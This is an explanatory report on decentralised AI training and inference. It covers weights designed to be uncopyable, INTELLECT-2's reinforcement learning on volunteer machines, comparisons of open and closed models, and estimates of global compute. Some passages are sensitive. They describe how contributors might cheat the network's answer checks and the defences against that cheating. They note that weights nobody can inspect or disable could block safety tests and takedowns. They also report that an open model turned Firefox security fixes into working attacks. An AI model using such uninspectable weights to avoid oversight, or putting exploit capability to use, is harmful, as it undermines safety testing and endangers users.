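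The company has a commercial reason to want weights that nobody can copy. Contributors can recover the high cost of training a large model only if users have to pay the network for access. In a fully open network, however, a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage of the model.

In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose to prevent this by changing the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does. For example, two stages with one weight each might multiply an input by 6 and then by 2, which is 12 in total. Multiplying the first weight by 3 and dividing the second by 3 gives 18 and ⅔, whose product is still 12. But someone who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it would have 6 and ⅔, so their copy would multiply by 4 instead of 12.

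In a real model, the weights are matrices. Neighbouring stages agree on a random matrix T, and one multiplies its output weights by T while the other multiplies its input weights by the inverse:

V_new = V × T

U_new = T⁻¹ × U

Both stages then delete T. After several changes, an attacker with mismatched stages would need the product of all the matrices in between, which nobody has kept.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, and the models' predictions hardly changed. When they combined layers from different times, the resulting model was no better than an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. That is a strong deterrent if training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, though a thief could still save up to 40% of the computation.

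These experiments all ran on single machines, so the idea remains untested in a real network. The security argument also assumes that no attacker can hold every stage at once, but Pluralis held every stage in its own run. The training tests used an optimiser called Muon, which is compatible with these changes to the weights, whereas Pluralis-8B used AdamW.

Long and colleagues warn that if this approach worked, nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would rule out some safety tests and could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown.

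### How far this is from a trillion weights

Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 tokens per weight would take about 4,650 times as much computation as training Pluralis-8B. The 100 or so machines that trained Pluralis-8B would need about 500 years, so finishing in one year would take around 50,000 of them. A mixture-of-experts model, which Pluralis-8B was not, would need much less computation but more communication.

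Memory is likely to limit larger models before slow links do. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models are easier to train over the internet because of the square-cube relation. But a model of about a trillion weights with the same proportions as Pluralis-8B would have about 156 layers of 6.4 billion weights each. The weights and gradients of one layer, stored as 16-bit numbers, would alone take up about 26 gigabytes, too much for a 24-gigabyte card. Splitting a layer between cards would require tensor parallelism, which Agora doesn't use.

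If participants had larger cards and each held one layer, 50,000 machines would provide more than 300 copies of every layer, compared with about 16 copies of each stage in Pluralis-8B. The copies' weights must stay similar, and the design would probably fail first because they would not. Pluralis chose not to add machines to the tail, even though it was slowing the whole network, because it feared that more than 16 copies would drift too far apart. With 16 copies of each layer, the network could use only about 2,500 machines, and training would take 20 years.

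Long argued in 2024 that trillion-weight models were already possible if developers made them very deep, so that each layer was small enough for a home card, but acknowledged that it was unclear how such depth would affect the model's quality. With stages the size of those in Pluralis-8B, the model would need about 800, so at 16 copies each it could use 13,000 machines and finish training in about four years. Every passage would then make some 1,600 round trips between its trainer and the workers. At the contributors' median delay of 28 milliseconds, each passage would spend 45 seconds waiting, compared with 0.4 seconds in the actual run. More trainers could keep the workers busy during these delays, but they would also put more load on the shared directory that machines use to find each other. That directory became roughly ten times slower when the first contributors joined.

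Faster chips would reduce the number of copies needed at each stage. Agora can use them, but Pluralis excluded most data-centre chips to show that it could manage without them. A trillion-weight run would probably need them, and home cards would then do only a small part of the work.

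## Reinforcement learning and inference on scattered machines

Covenant AI and Pluralis trained their models to predict text, and their machines had to exchange results throughout. Developers now follow that stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, software marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Slow connections between machines matter much less at this stage, because most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do on its own.

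### How reinforcement learning divides the work

A popular method called GRPO handles each problem in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 16.
2. A checker gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer a score of 0.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers it for the rest.

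If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO normally also divides these numbers by the spread of the scores. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

Only the fourth step changes the weights. Any machine with a copy of the model can do the first three and send back text and scores. It needs new weights from time to time, but they can arrive late. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep writing answers with a version of the model that is a few rounds old. These answers can still be scored as right or wrong, so they remain useful as long as the old and current versions are similar.

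*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its scores rose about as fast with weights up to four rounds old as with current ones. The model was small and its answers were short, so the result is only modest evidence about large reasoning models.

### INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 is a model with 32 billion weights from Prime Intellect, the start-up that had trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet. Jaghouar and colleagues at the company started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained, and ran two main experiments within two weeks. Epoch AI puts the number of contributing nodes at more than 800.

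The contributors generated answers to problems from a collection of 259,000 in mathematics and 26,000 in programming. Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. A central cluster that Prime Intellect trusted then used them to update the weights.

Most of the traffic went from the relay servers to the contributors. After each round, the servers sent every contributor a new 62-gigabyte copy of the weights, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits per second. If all 4,096 answers ran to 10,000 tokens, the whole network would send back about 41 million tokens, or about 0.16 gigabytes at four bytes per token. This suits home connections, which usually download faster than they upload. At 200 megabits per second, downloading the weights would take 41 minutes.

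In the experiment with longer answers, it took 43 minutes to send out new weights and collect a full batch, including 29 minutes after contributors had the weights. The cluster trained on a batch in 21 minutes, so it could finish about two rounds in that time. Jaghouar and colleagues let the answers lag two rounds behind the latest weights, so the cluster seldom had to wait.

The training method caused more trouble than the network did. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by r, the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability before the update. The usual formula puts no upper limit on r for tokens in wrong answers. An advantage of −0.25 and an r of 100 give −25, and a few such values can wreck a model. Jaghouar and colleagues capped r at 4, which limits the same token to −1. Training became much steadier, although the models in their preliminary experiments still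 collapsed eventually. A central cluster would face the same problem, because it has little to do with slow links.

### Checking answers from strangers

Contributors could save money by running a smaller model, or by running the right one carelessly. Prime Intellect's main defence is TOPLOC. As the model writes, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and the contributor's software sends a compact fingerprint of these lists for every 32 tokens. A trusted machine, the validator, then runs the answer through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times as fast as writing the answer, because the validator already has all the tokens and can process them together, while the contributor has to generate them one at a time. The comparison allows for small differences between types of chip but detects a different or compressed model.

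Fingerprints alone would leave some easy ways to cheat, and Jaghouar and colleagues added a check for each:

- A contributor could write the answer with a small model, then run the large one over it once to get a genuine fingerprint. The large model would have considered many of those tokens very unlikely, so the validator looks for an excess of improbable tokens.
- Short answers are cheaper to write. An answer must therefore reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability of more than 10%.
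- Easy problems would look attractive too. A formula based on the contributor's address, the round and the number of earlier submissions determines which problems each machine gets.

Validators check only a random sample of submitted files, and a contributor who fails a check is penalised and has to leave. If validators check one file in ten, someone who cheats on every file has a 90% chance of getting away with the first but only a 12% chance of submitting 20 without being caught.

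The marking seems less secure. Contributors' machines ran the programs the model wrote and reported the scores, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe only one check on those scores, which is that they fall within a permitted range. A saboteur who marked wrong answers as right might have gone undetected. Validators could guard against this by re-marking a sample of the answers, which takes little compute for mathematics and short programs.

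These checks work because reinforcement learning breaks the job into pieces that someone else can repeat exactly. Covenant AI's validators had the harder task of estimating whether each contribution improved the model.

### Who did the work, and whether it helped

Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so the contributors did roughly four-fifths of the total. The ratio was this high partly because the software discarded every group in which all the answers were right or all were wrong. Almost every group of 16 is useful when a model solves a problem half the time, but if it solves the problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups contain a right answer, and the machines have to write nearly seven groups for each useful one. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore expect the contributors' share to grow as models move on to harder problems. Epoch AI points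 out that writing is also slow for the amount of arithmetic it takes, because the speed of a chip's memory limits it.

The remaining fifth, which included every change to the weights, stayed on Prime Intellect's cluster. Contributors also needed more than one gaming card, because the weights alone would fill most of three 24-gigabyte cards and TOPLOC ruled out using a compressed version.

INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on the model it started from:

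| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 66.3% | 66.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4% | 81.5% |

The AIME test set for each year has 30 questions, so the largest gain is less than one question. Random variation between runs can be larger than that. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine smaller models 20 times each, changing only the random numbers that affect which tokens a model picks, and scores typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

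The gain may not exist. Kryś and colleagues, citing Hochlehnert and colleagues, report that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B. They add that the cause could be decentralised training or a wider weakness in this kind of reinforcement learning. The second explanation looks more likely. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' main comparison, which covers models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, reinforcement learning did not improve most of the models that had already been trained in reasoning. Jaghouar and colleagues themselves attribute the small improvement to the large amount of reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had.

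INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that strangers' machines can supply most of the computation for reinforcement learning and that the network can catch common kinds of cheating, but weak evidence that the resulting model is better. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI still described it as the largest decentralised run of its kind. By then, Prime Intellect had trained the model's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. *AuroraRL* (2026) proposes a faster and more fault-tolerant system for reinforcement learning over a decentralised network.

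A much larger model would be hard to train this way. At the same precision, a model with a trillion weights would take up about 2,000 gigabytes and take seven and a half hours to send to a contributor at 590 megabits per second. At 21 minutes a round, the answers would be more than 20 rounds out of date, far beyond the four that Jaghouar and colleagues tested. Few contributors would have enough memory for such a model, so several would have to run one copy together.

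### The cost of delay when machines share a model

Running a model across several machines is much easier than training it that way. Each machine holds some of the layers, as in Agora, but the machines don't have to send back gradients or keep copies in agreement. The difficulty is that a language model generates one token at a time, and each token has to go through every layer before the model can start on the next.

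Suppose eight machines in different cities each hold an eighth of the layers, and a message takes 40 milliseconds to get from one to the next. The last machine has to send each new token back to the first, so a token makes eight trips:

8 × 40 milliseconds = 320 milliseconds

The system therefore cannot generate a single reply faster than about three tokens per second, however fast the chips are. At that rate, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would take nearly an hour to start answering.

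Many replies can share the machines, though. If each machine needs 10 milliseconds to process a token, the full circuit takes 400 milliseconds and one reply gets 2.5 tokens per second. Each machine is busy for only 10 of those 400 milliseconds, so it could serve 40 replies in turn, and the group would produce 100 tokens per second. This arrangement is poor for someone waiting for an answer, or for an AI agent whose every action depends on the last, but much better for jobs that need many separate answers, such as reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect has already divided models this way to generate training data, in a project called SYNTHETIC-2.

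Bandwidth hardly matters while the model is generating text. In a model as wide as Pluralis-8B, each machine passes on 5,120 numbers per token, which take just over a millisecond to send at 60 megabits per second. Bandwidth matters more when the model processes a long prompt, because each machine has to pass on the numbers for all of its tokens. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each transfer would take about 11 seconds.

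There are two main ways to reduce the delay. Using machines in the same city might cut the delay between them from 40 milliseconds to 5, which would raise the limit to 25 tokens per second. Software can also predict several tokens ahead and have the full model check them all in one circuit. If each circuit yielded three tokens on average, the limit over the longer distances would rise from three tokens per second to about nine.

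### From Petals to desktop clusters

Petals, a volunteer network that researchers launched in 2022, was an early implementation of this idea. Its users' computers held different layers of BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, and together could run it over the internet at about one token per second.

Mesh LLM, a more recent system, follows a similar plan. McKelvey (2026) describes it in *Mesh LLM*, a post on the blog of iroh, the networking software it uses. Each request can run on the user's own machine or on another that already holds the model. If the model is too big for any one machine, Mesh LLM can divide its layers among several. The catalogue has more than 40 models, the largest with 235 billion weights. No central server runs the network, but two relays carry traffic between machines that can't reach each other directly. The relays get round the firewalls that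 made Agora turn some contributors away. McKelvey gives no speeds for divided models, and the 40-millisecond arithmetic applies to Mesh LLM as much as to Petals.

Machines on one desk avoid most of the delay. NVIDIA (2026) linked eight of its DGX Spark desktop computers, each with 128 gigabytes of memory, and ran GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. With most of them rounded to 4 bits, the weights take up about 470 gigabytes. A single user got 31 tokens per second, ten times the limit in the eight-city example, and eight simultaneous users got 67 in total. NVIDIA also reports 18 tokens per second for each of the eight, which fits that total only if they weren't all receiving text at the same time. These are NVIDIA's own measurements, but they are specific enough for any buyer to check.

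Delay slowed the machines even when they sat on the same desk. In another of NVIDIA's tests, the machines split every layer of a smaller model between them, so they had to exchange results many times for each token. Eight machines were 3.05 times as fast as one with ordinary software, and 4.43 times as fast with software that shortens the delay in each exchange. This method would be too slow to use over the internet, where a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer would take nearly five seconds per token at 40 milliseconds an exchange.

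Even one of the largest downloadable models can therefore run outside a data centre once it is trained. But the eight desktop machines together produced only enough text for a small office, so they couldn't serve large numbers of people.

### How far open models trail the best ones

People running models at home or in an office have to use open-weight models, because the companies with the strongest models don't release their weights. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its general index of ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, put the lag at two to five months in its autumn 2026 report, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page. Hugging Face has an interest in open models looking good, but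 its range includes Epoch AI's average.

More specialised tests tend to show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a gap of about seven months in September 2026 on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October it put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, six to seven months behind. Government testers found similar gaps for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) rated GLM-5.2 about level on narrow cybersecurity tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI estimated the overall lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability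 to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Tests with public questions probably make open models look better than they are. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared nine tests with public questions to eight with secret ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, which is harder when the questions are secret.

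A lag in months can also hide a large gap in ability, because it measures the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. The best closed model may by then be much more capable. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had caught up with GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. Both scored about 51 on a widely used index, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

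Models that run on a single gaming card take longer to catch up, because the card can hold only a fairly small model. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the delay was a year or less. Its original text, copied on the Longterm Wiki, gives 6 to 12 months for a card like NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The estimate is more than a year old and may not apply to the cards and models of late 2026.

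In October 2026, the desktop cluster of eight linked machines could run GLM-5.3. The model's cybersecurity skills matched those of the best closed models of the previous spring, though rounding the weights may have weakened them. Epoch AI reported the same month that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

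Companies trained these models in data centres, even though the models can run elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is 12 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet. Even INTELLECT-2 began with a model that Alibaba had trained and given away.

Someone who owns eight desktop machines can keep running GLM-5.3 as long as the hardware lasts. To get a better model, they have to wait for a company with a large cluster to train one and publish the weights. Kryś and colleagues point out that the companies now doing this could stop, and that decentralised training would then matter much more as another way to obtain models that anyone can run.

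## How much computing power decentralised networks could gather

A decentralised network needs enough machines, which better compression can't supply. Covenant-72B, one of the largest training runs over the internet so far, combined the work of at most 20 servers at a time, while the strongest models come from companies with hundreds of thousands of chips. The evidence on how far such networks could grow comes from past growth, counts of the world's chips and comparisons with older networks. It gives only rough limits, which differ more than a hundredfold depending on the comparison.

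### The gap, and whether it is closing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest central ones. Decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year by its estimate, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year, and the time needed to close it would be

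years = log(gap) / log(20 / 5)

A 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, so it presumably used unrounded figures. The growth rate is also rough, because 600,000-fold growth works out at 20-fold a year over four and a half years but 14-fold a year over five.

Decentralised training runs in 2026 have not kept up with the trend of 20-fold growth a year, which would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the 6 × 10²³ at the top of Epoch AI's range for earlier runs.

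According to Epoch AI, the largest known central run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is still about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest known decentralised run used. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers seldom publish how much computation they use. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run of December 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

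| Comparison | Gap | Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B and Grok 4 | 1,000 | 20-fold | 5 years |
| Covenant-72B and the projected frontier | 10,000 | 20-fold | 6.6 years |
| The same, with slower growth | 10,000 | 14-fold | 9 years |
| The same, with growth since INTELLECT-1 | 10,000 | 5-fold | Never |

The last row uses the eightfold increase from INTELLECT-1, in late 2024, to Covenant-72B, in March 2026. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and a single large run could restore the old rate. Still, the 20-fold figure describes growth from a tiny base, and a tiny network is easier to multiply than one that already rents expensive servers.

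### The largest data centres

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, in which a newer chip counts as several H100s. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If training achieves 30% of that, as Epoch AI assumes for large sites, one H100 performs about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A training run the size of Grok 4's would therefore need about 100,000 H100s for 100 days.

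Several single sites now have far more than that. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. About one in five of these estimates is likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order is uncertain.

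Colossus 2 leads in computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. At 30% of peak speed, that many chips could do all the arithmetic for training Covenant-72B in about 12 minutes. The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

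### The world's stock of chips

Even these sites hold only a small part of the world's AI chips. In its December 2025 article, Epoch AI put the total at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest site had about 300,000 of them, or less than 2%. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running. The stock has since been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate it would have passed 40 million by autumn 2026, and Colossus 2 would hold less than 3% of it.

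With one per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 200,000, a network could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, twice the computation used to train Grok 4.

Most of the world's AI computing capacity already belongs to companies with other plans for it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, so a participant could join a decentralised network with rented chips, but would then pay data-centre prices for machines that communicate over slow links.

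Idle chips look more promising. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If idle chips accounted for the whole shortfall, millions of H100-equivalents would be free at any moment. That figure is surely too high, because chips under repair can't join a network, and chips waiting for data draw less power but are still in use. Owners would also want their chips back whenever demand rose.

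Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from five large designers, which leaves out gaming cards. It compares chips by their specifications on paper and includes those that customers have received but not yet switched on.

The size of the chip stock also casts doubt on the long extrapolation. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year for five and a half years, decentralised runs would need about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to match it. Training at that scale would occupy nearly 700 million H100s for 100 days, about 34 times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The capacity sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Neither frontier nor decentralised training can keep growing at its current rate indefinitely without taking an ever larger share of the world's chips.

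### Folding@home

Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, using people's home computers. During the COVID-19 pandemic it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. If a network sustained that speed for 100 days, it would perform

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is about what GPT-4 took. By contrast, Lee estimated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of that size every month.

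Gensyn's *GPT@home*, an essay from a start-up that builds networks for decentralised training, says the volunteers contributed 2 million devices. Together these were about as fast as 6,000 of the H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3. Many of the devices had too little memory to be useful for training a large model. The devices also worked on separate simulations and never had to exchange results. The record dates from a global emergency, when people had an unusually strong reason to help.

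The comparison is too pessimistic in other respects. Physics simulations need more precise arithmetic than language models do, and graphics cards are much faster at lower precision. Home cards have also improved since 2020. The same number of volunteers could therefore offer considerably more computing power for AI today, if they had suitable cards.

### Bitcoin

Gensyn argues that volunteer projects can only grow so large because contributors bear all the costs themselves. Bitcoin pays the owners of its machines, and its network has grown much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the network has about $28 billion of equipment, based on one mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash per second (a measure of mining speed) and the network's total of 943 exahashes per second. It rounds this to $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could train a model using 3 ×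 10²⁷ FLOP.

This compares sums of money, because Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train a model. It also assumes that thousands of separate owners would get as much computing power for $30 billion as one company buying in bulk for one site. They would probably pay more for each chip, and infrequent synchronisation would waste some of the computation.

Gensyn instead compares electricity use. It estimates that Bitcoin consumes about 150 terawatt-hours a year, or 17 gigawatts continuously. That is a hundred times as much as a cluster of 100,000 H100s, then the largest that companies were planning. But mining equipment is cheap for the power it draws, whereas the New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. Comparing electricity therefore overstates, by a factor of more than ten, the size of the AI network that the money spent on Bitcoin mining equipment could buy.

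Gensyn also predicted that paid networks would continue to exceed AI data centres several times over. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks now have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, close to Bitcoin's power consumption.

Epoch AI concludes from the two comparisons that the largest decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. That range is inconsistent with its own estimate of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for Covenant AI's network, because Folding@home was less than three times as fast as that. Covenant-72B's batch sizes imply a speed of 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which would give a range of about 35- to 4,300-fold, consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion.

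Epoch AI says that, with longer training, decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large, and that rapid growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. Three to six years would be right for growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap with the frontier closes. If these size limits are anywhere near correct, decentralised training would reach them well before it caught up with the frontier.

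### Home graphics cards

No reliable count of home graphics cards suitable for training seems to exist. The nearest substitute is the number of cards that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum until 2022. Gensyn says that at its peak the network used about 70 terawatt-hours a year, spread across "several million GPUs". These figures don't agree, because 70 terawatt-hours a year is 8 gigawatts, enough to run 40 million cards at 200 watts each. Either figure would mean that payment attracted millions of cards. However, mining needed only a few gigabytes of memory per card, while Pluralis required 24.

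The roughly 100 machines in the Pluralis-8B run averaged about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP per second each. At that rate, matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take roughly 640,000 machines. That is a small fraction of the number of cards that mined Ethereum, though a network could gather that many only if enough of today's cards have the memory. Pluralis' training method, with about 16 copies of each stage, is also far from able to use that many machines.

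### Why anyone would contribute

Someone who already owns a good graphics card can lend it cheaply. A computer that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $1.80 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity for 640,000 such machines over 100 days would cost about $115 million. Renting servers costs far more. The servers for Covenant-72B would have cost about $2.6 million to rent at mid-2026 prices, and a run the size of Grok 4 would cost around $2.7 billion at the same price per FLOP. Decentralised training therefore makes the most economic sense on hardware that people bought for another purpose and leave idle.

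Networks that need more than this have to pay for it, and most plan to pay in tokens, a cryptocurrency they issue themselves. Suppose a network issues 1,000 tokens a day, each worth $2, and divides them equally among 10 participants. Each earns $200 a day. If running a server costs $150 a day, more people will join until each share falls to about that amount, at about 13 participants. If the token price falls to $1, the network can support only about six. A network can therefore buy only about as much computing as its new tokens are worth on the market, however good its software is.

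A network can issue tokens before it has any income, which is one advantage they have over ordinary wages. Gensyn points out that a network can reward early contributors generously, in an asset that may rise in value as the network grows, and reduce the rewards once it is large enough. Gensyn sees the main danger as paying for a lot of computing that nobody wants to use. It also warns of trouble with regulators if the network isn't decentralised enough.

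Someone eventually has to buy the tokens. Bitcoin's buyers want the coins and don't care whether the calculations are useful. A training network can rely on speculators for a while, but it will probably need paying customers for its models in the long run, which is why Pluralis wants weights that nobody can copy. A network with open weights would need a sponsor or another product to sell.

In mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues estimated funding for the most prominent start-ups at $145 million, which would pay for about a twentieth of a Grok 4-sized training run on rented servers. Contributors with data-centre chips may also find better uses for them. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that a shortage of computing power was likely soon if current trends continued, particularly for AI agents that handle long inputs. A shortage would raise the rent that chip owners could earn elsewhere, so they would expect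 higher payments from a network.

### Large companies can use the same methods

Anyone can use training methods that tolerate slow links, including the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI lists three Amazon sites that serve Anthropic. Based on its June 2026 figures and projections, New Carlisle would have about 820,000 H100-equivalents by the autumn, the Madison site 510,000 and Ridgeland 170,000. A training run across all three could use 1.5 million, 1.8 times as many as New Carlisle alone.

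Better communication methods help a network of strangers more in relative terms, because it could hardly train a large model without them. But a company that links its sites can add hundreds of thousands of chips to a run, whereas the Covenant-72B network needed about 160 in total. These methods therefore make larger decentralised runs possible, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap in computing power between such networks and large companies.

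Companies can also move chips to training from other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and divided its computing roughly equally between research and serving users, so OpenAI could enlarge its biggest training run without buying more chips.

Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the public internet, because they can afford to build more efficient data centres. Smaller developers can also avoid this when they have the money. Prime Intellect did so with INTELLECT-3, after training both its predecessors on contributors' machines. In February 2026 it launched a managed service for customers who want to train their own models, and it tells them in *Introducing Lab* (2026) they needn't worry about "the costs of massive GPU clusters".

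Prime Intellect's website, *Own Your Intelligence*, describes a project with NVIDIA in which about 11 hours of reinforcement learning on 128 GB200 chips raised a model's score on an office automation test from 34.0% to 57.7%. Intel Capital, an investor in the company, reports a $130 million funding round and more than 6,000 customers, and describes the business as a set of tools for training, running and improving models.

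A company that knew how to train on strangers' machines chose a central cluster for its next model, which suggests that the savings from decentralised training were too small to outweigh the inconvenience. The choice doesn't prove that decentralised training failed, because customers may simply prefer a service with one responsible supplier. Epoch AI also thinks the methods behind INTELLECT-3 could later help with larger decentralised runs.

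### Large computers outside the hyperscalers

People who want AI to depend less on a few companies can spread training across scattered machines or use a large computer that those companies don't own.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, is training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active for each token. The foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, and his wife Lori donated the computing power. The main training phase is planned to end on 1 December 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The project publishes its code, data recipe and training curves during the run. The plan was to use 11 racks of GB200 chips for about three months, totalling 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

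Eleven racks hold 792 chips, far fewer than a hyperscale data centre, yet the planned run is more than five times the size of Covenant-72B. One donation has therefore paid for more training than any network of strangers has managed. The project is independent of the hyperscalers but depends on a donor whose company supplies most of the hyperscalers' chips.

Public supercomputers can provide more. JUPITER, a publicly funded machine in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, so it is hyperscale in size, though no hyperscale company owns it. The EUROPA consortium (the company Domyn and two Fraunhofer research institutes) won a European competition to build an open model there that covers all 24 official EU languages. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, November 2026) describes how the consortium prepared JUPITER to train a model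 with 952 billion weights, 33 billion of them active for each token.

At first each chip processed 90 tokens per second. The connections between servers were 36 times slower than the link between each AI chip and its CPU, so the engineers moved intermediate results into the CPU's memory and reduced the traffic between servers. These and other changes raised the speed to about 1,300 tokens per second, with 384 chips sharing one copy of the model.

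By the usual 6-FLOP rule, those 384 chips perform about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, somewhat more than the whole Covenant-72B network. If the speed per chip held across all of JUPITER, the machine would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days of training. That is over 100 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B and a tenth of that used for Grok 4.

Simpson reports training speeds, so the quality of the finished model is still unknown. The consortium is also unlikely to get the whole machine for 100 days, because hundreds of other research projects share it.

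## Whether general intelligence needs that much computing power

Comparing decentralised networks with Grok 4 is useful only if AGI needs about as much computation as today's largest training runs, and nobody knows whether it does. Larger runs have kept producing more capable models, which suggests that AGI needs a great deal of computation, but the human brain suggests that far less could be enough.

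### The record of scaling

A model's loss falls predictably as developers use more computation to train it. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve in which loss is proportional to C^−0.048, where C is the total computation. On this curve, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 10%, and a thousand times as much by about 28%. The returns diminish, but companies have found them reliable enough to spend tens of billions of dollars on a single site.

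Every leading model of 2026 came from large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its general index of ability, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The gap of about 76 points is more than nine times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

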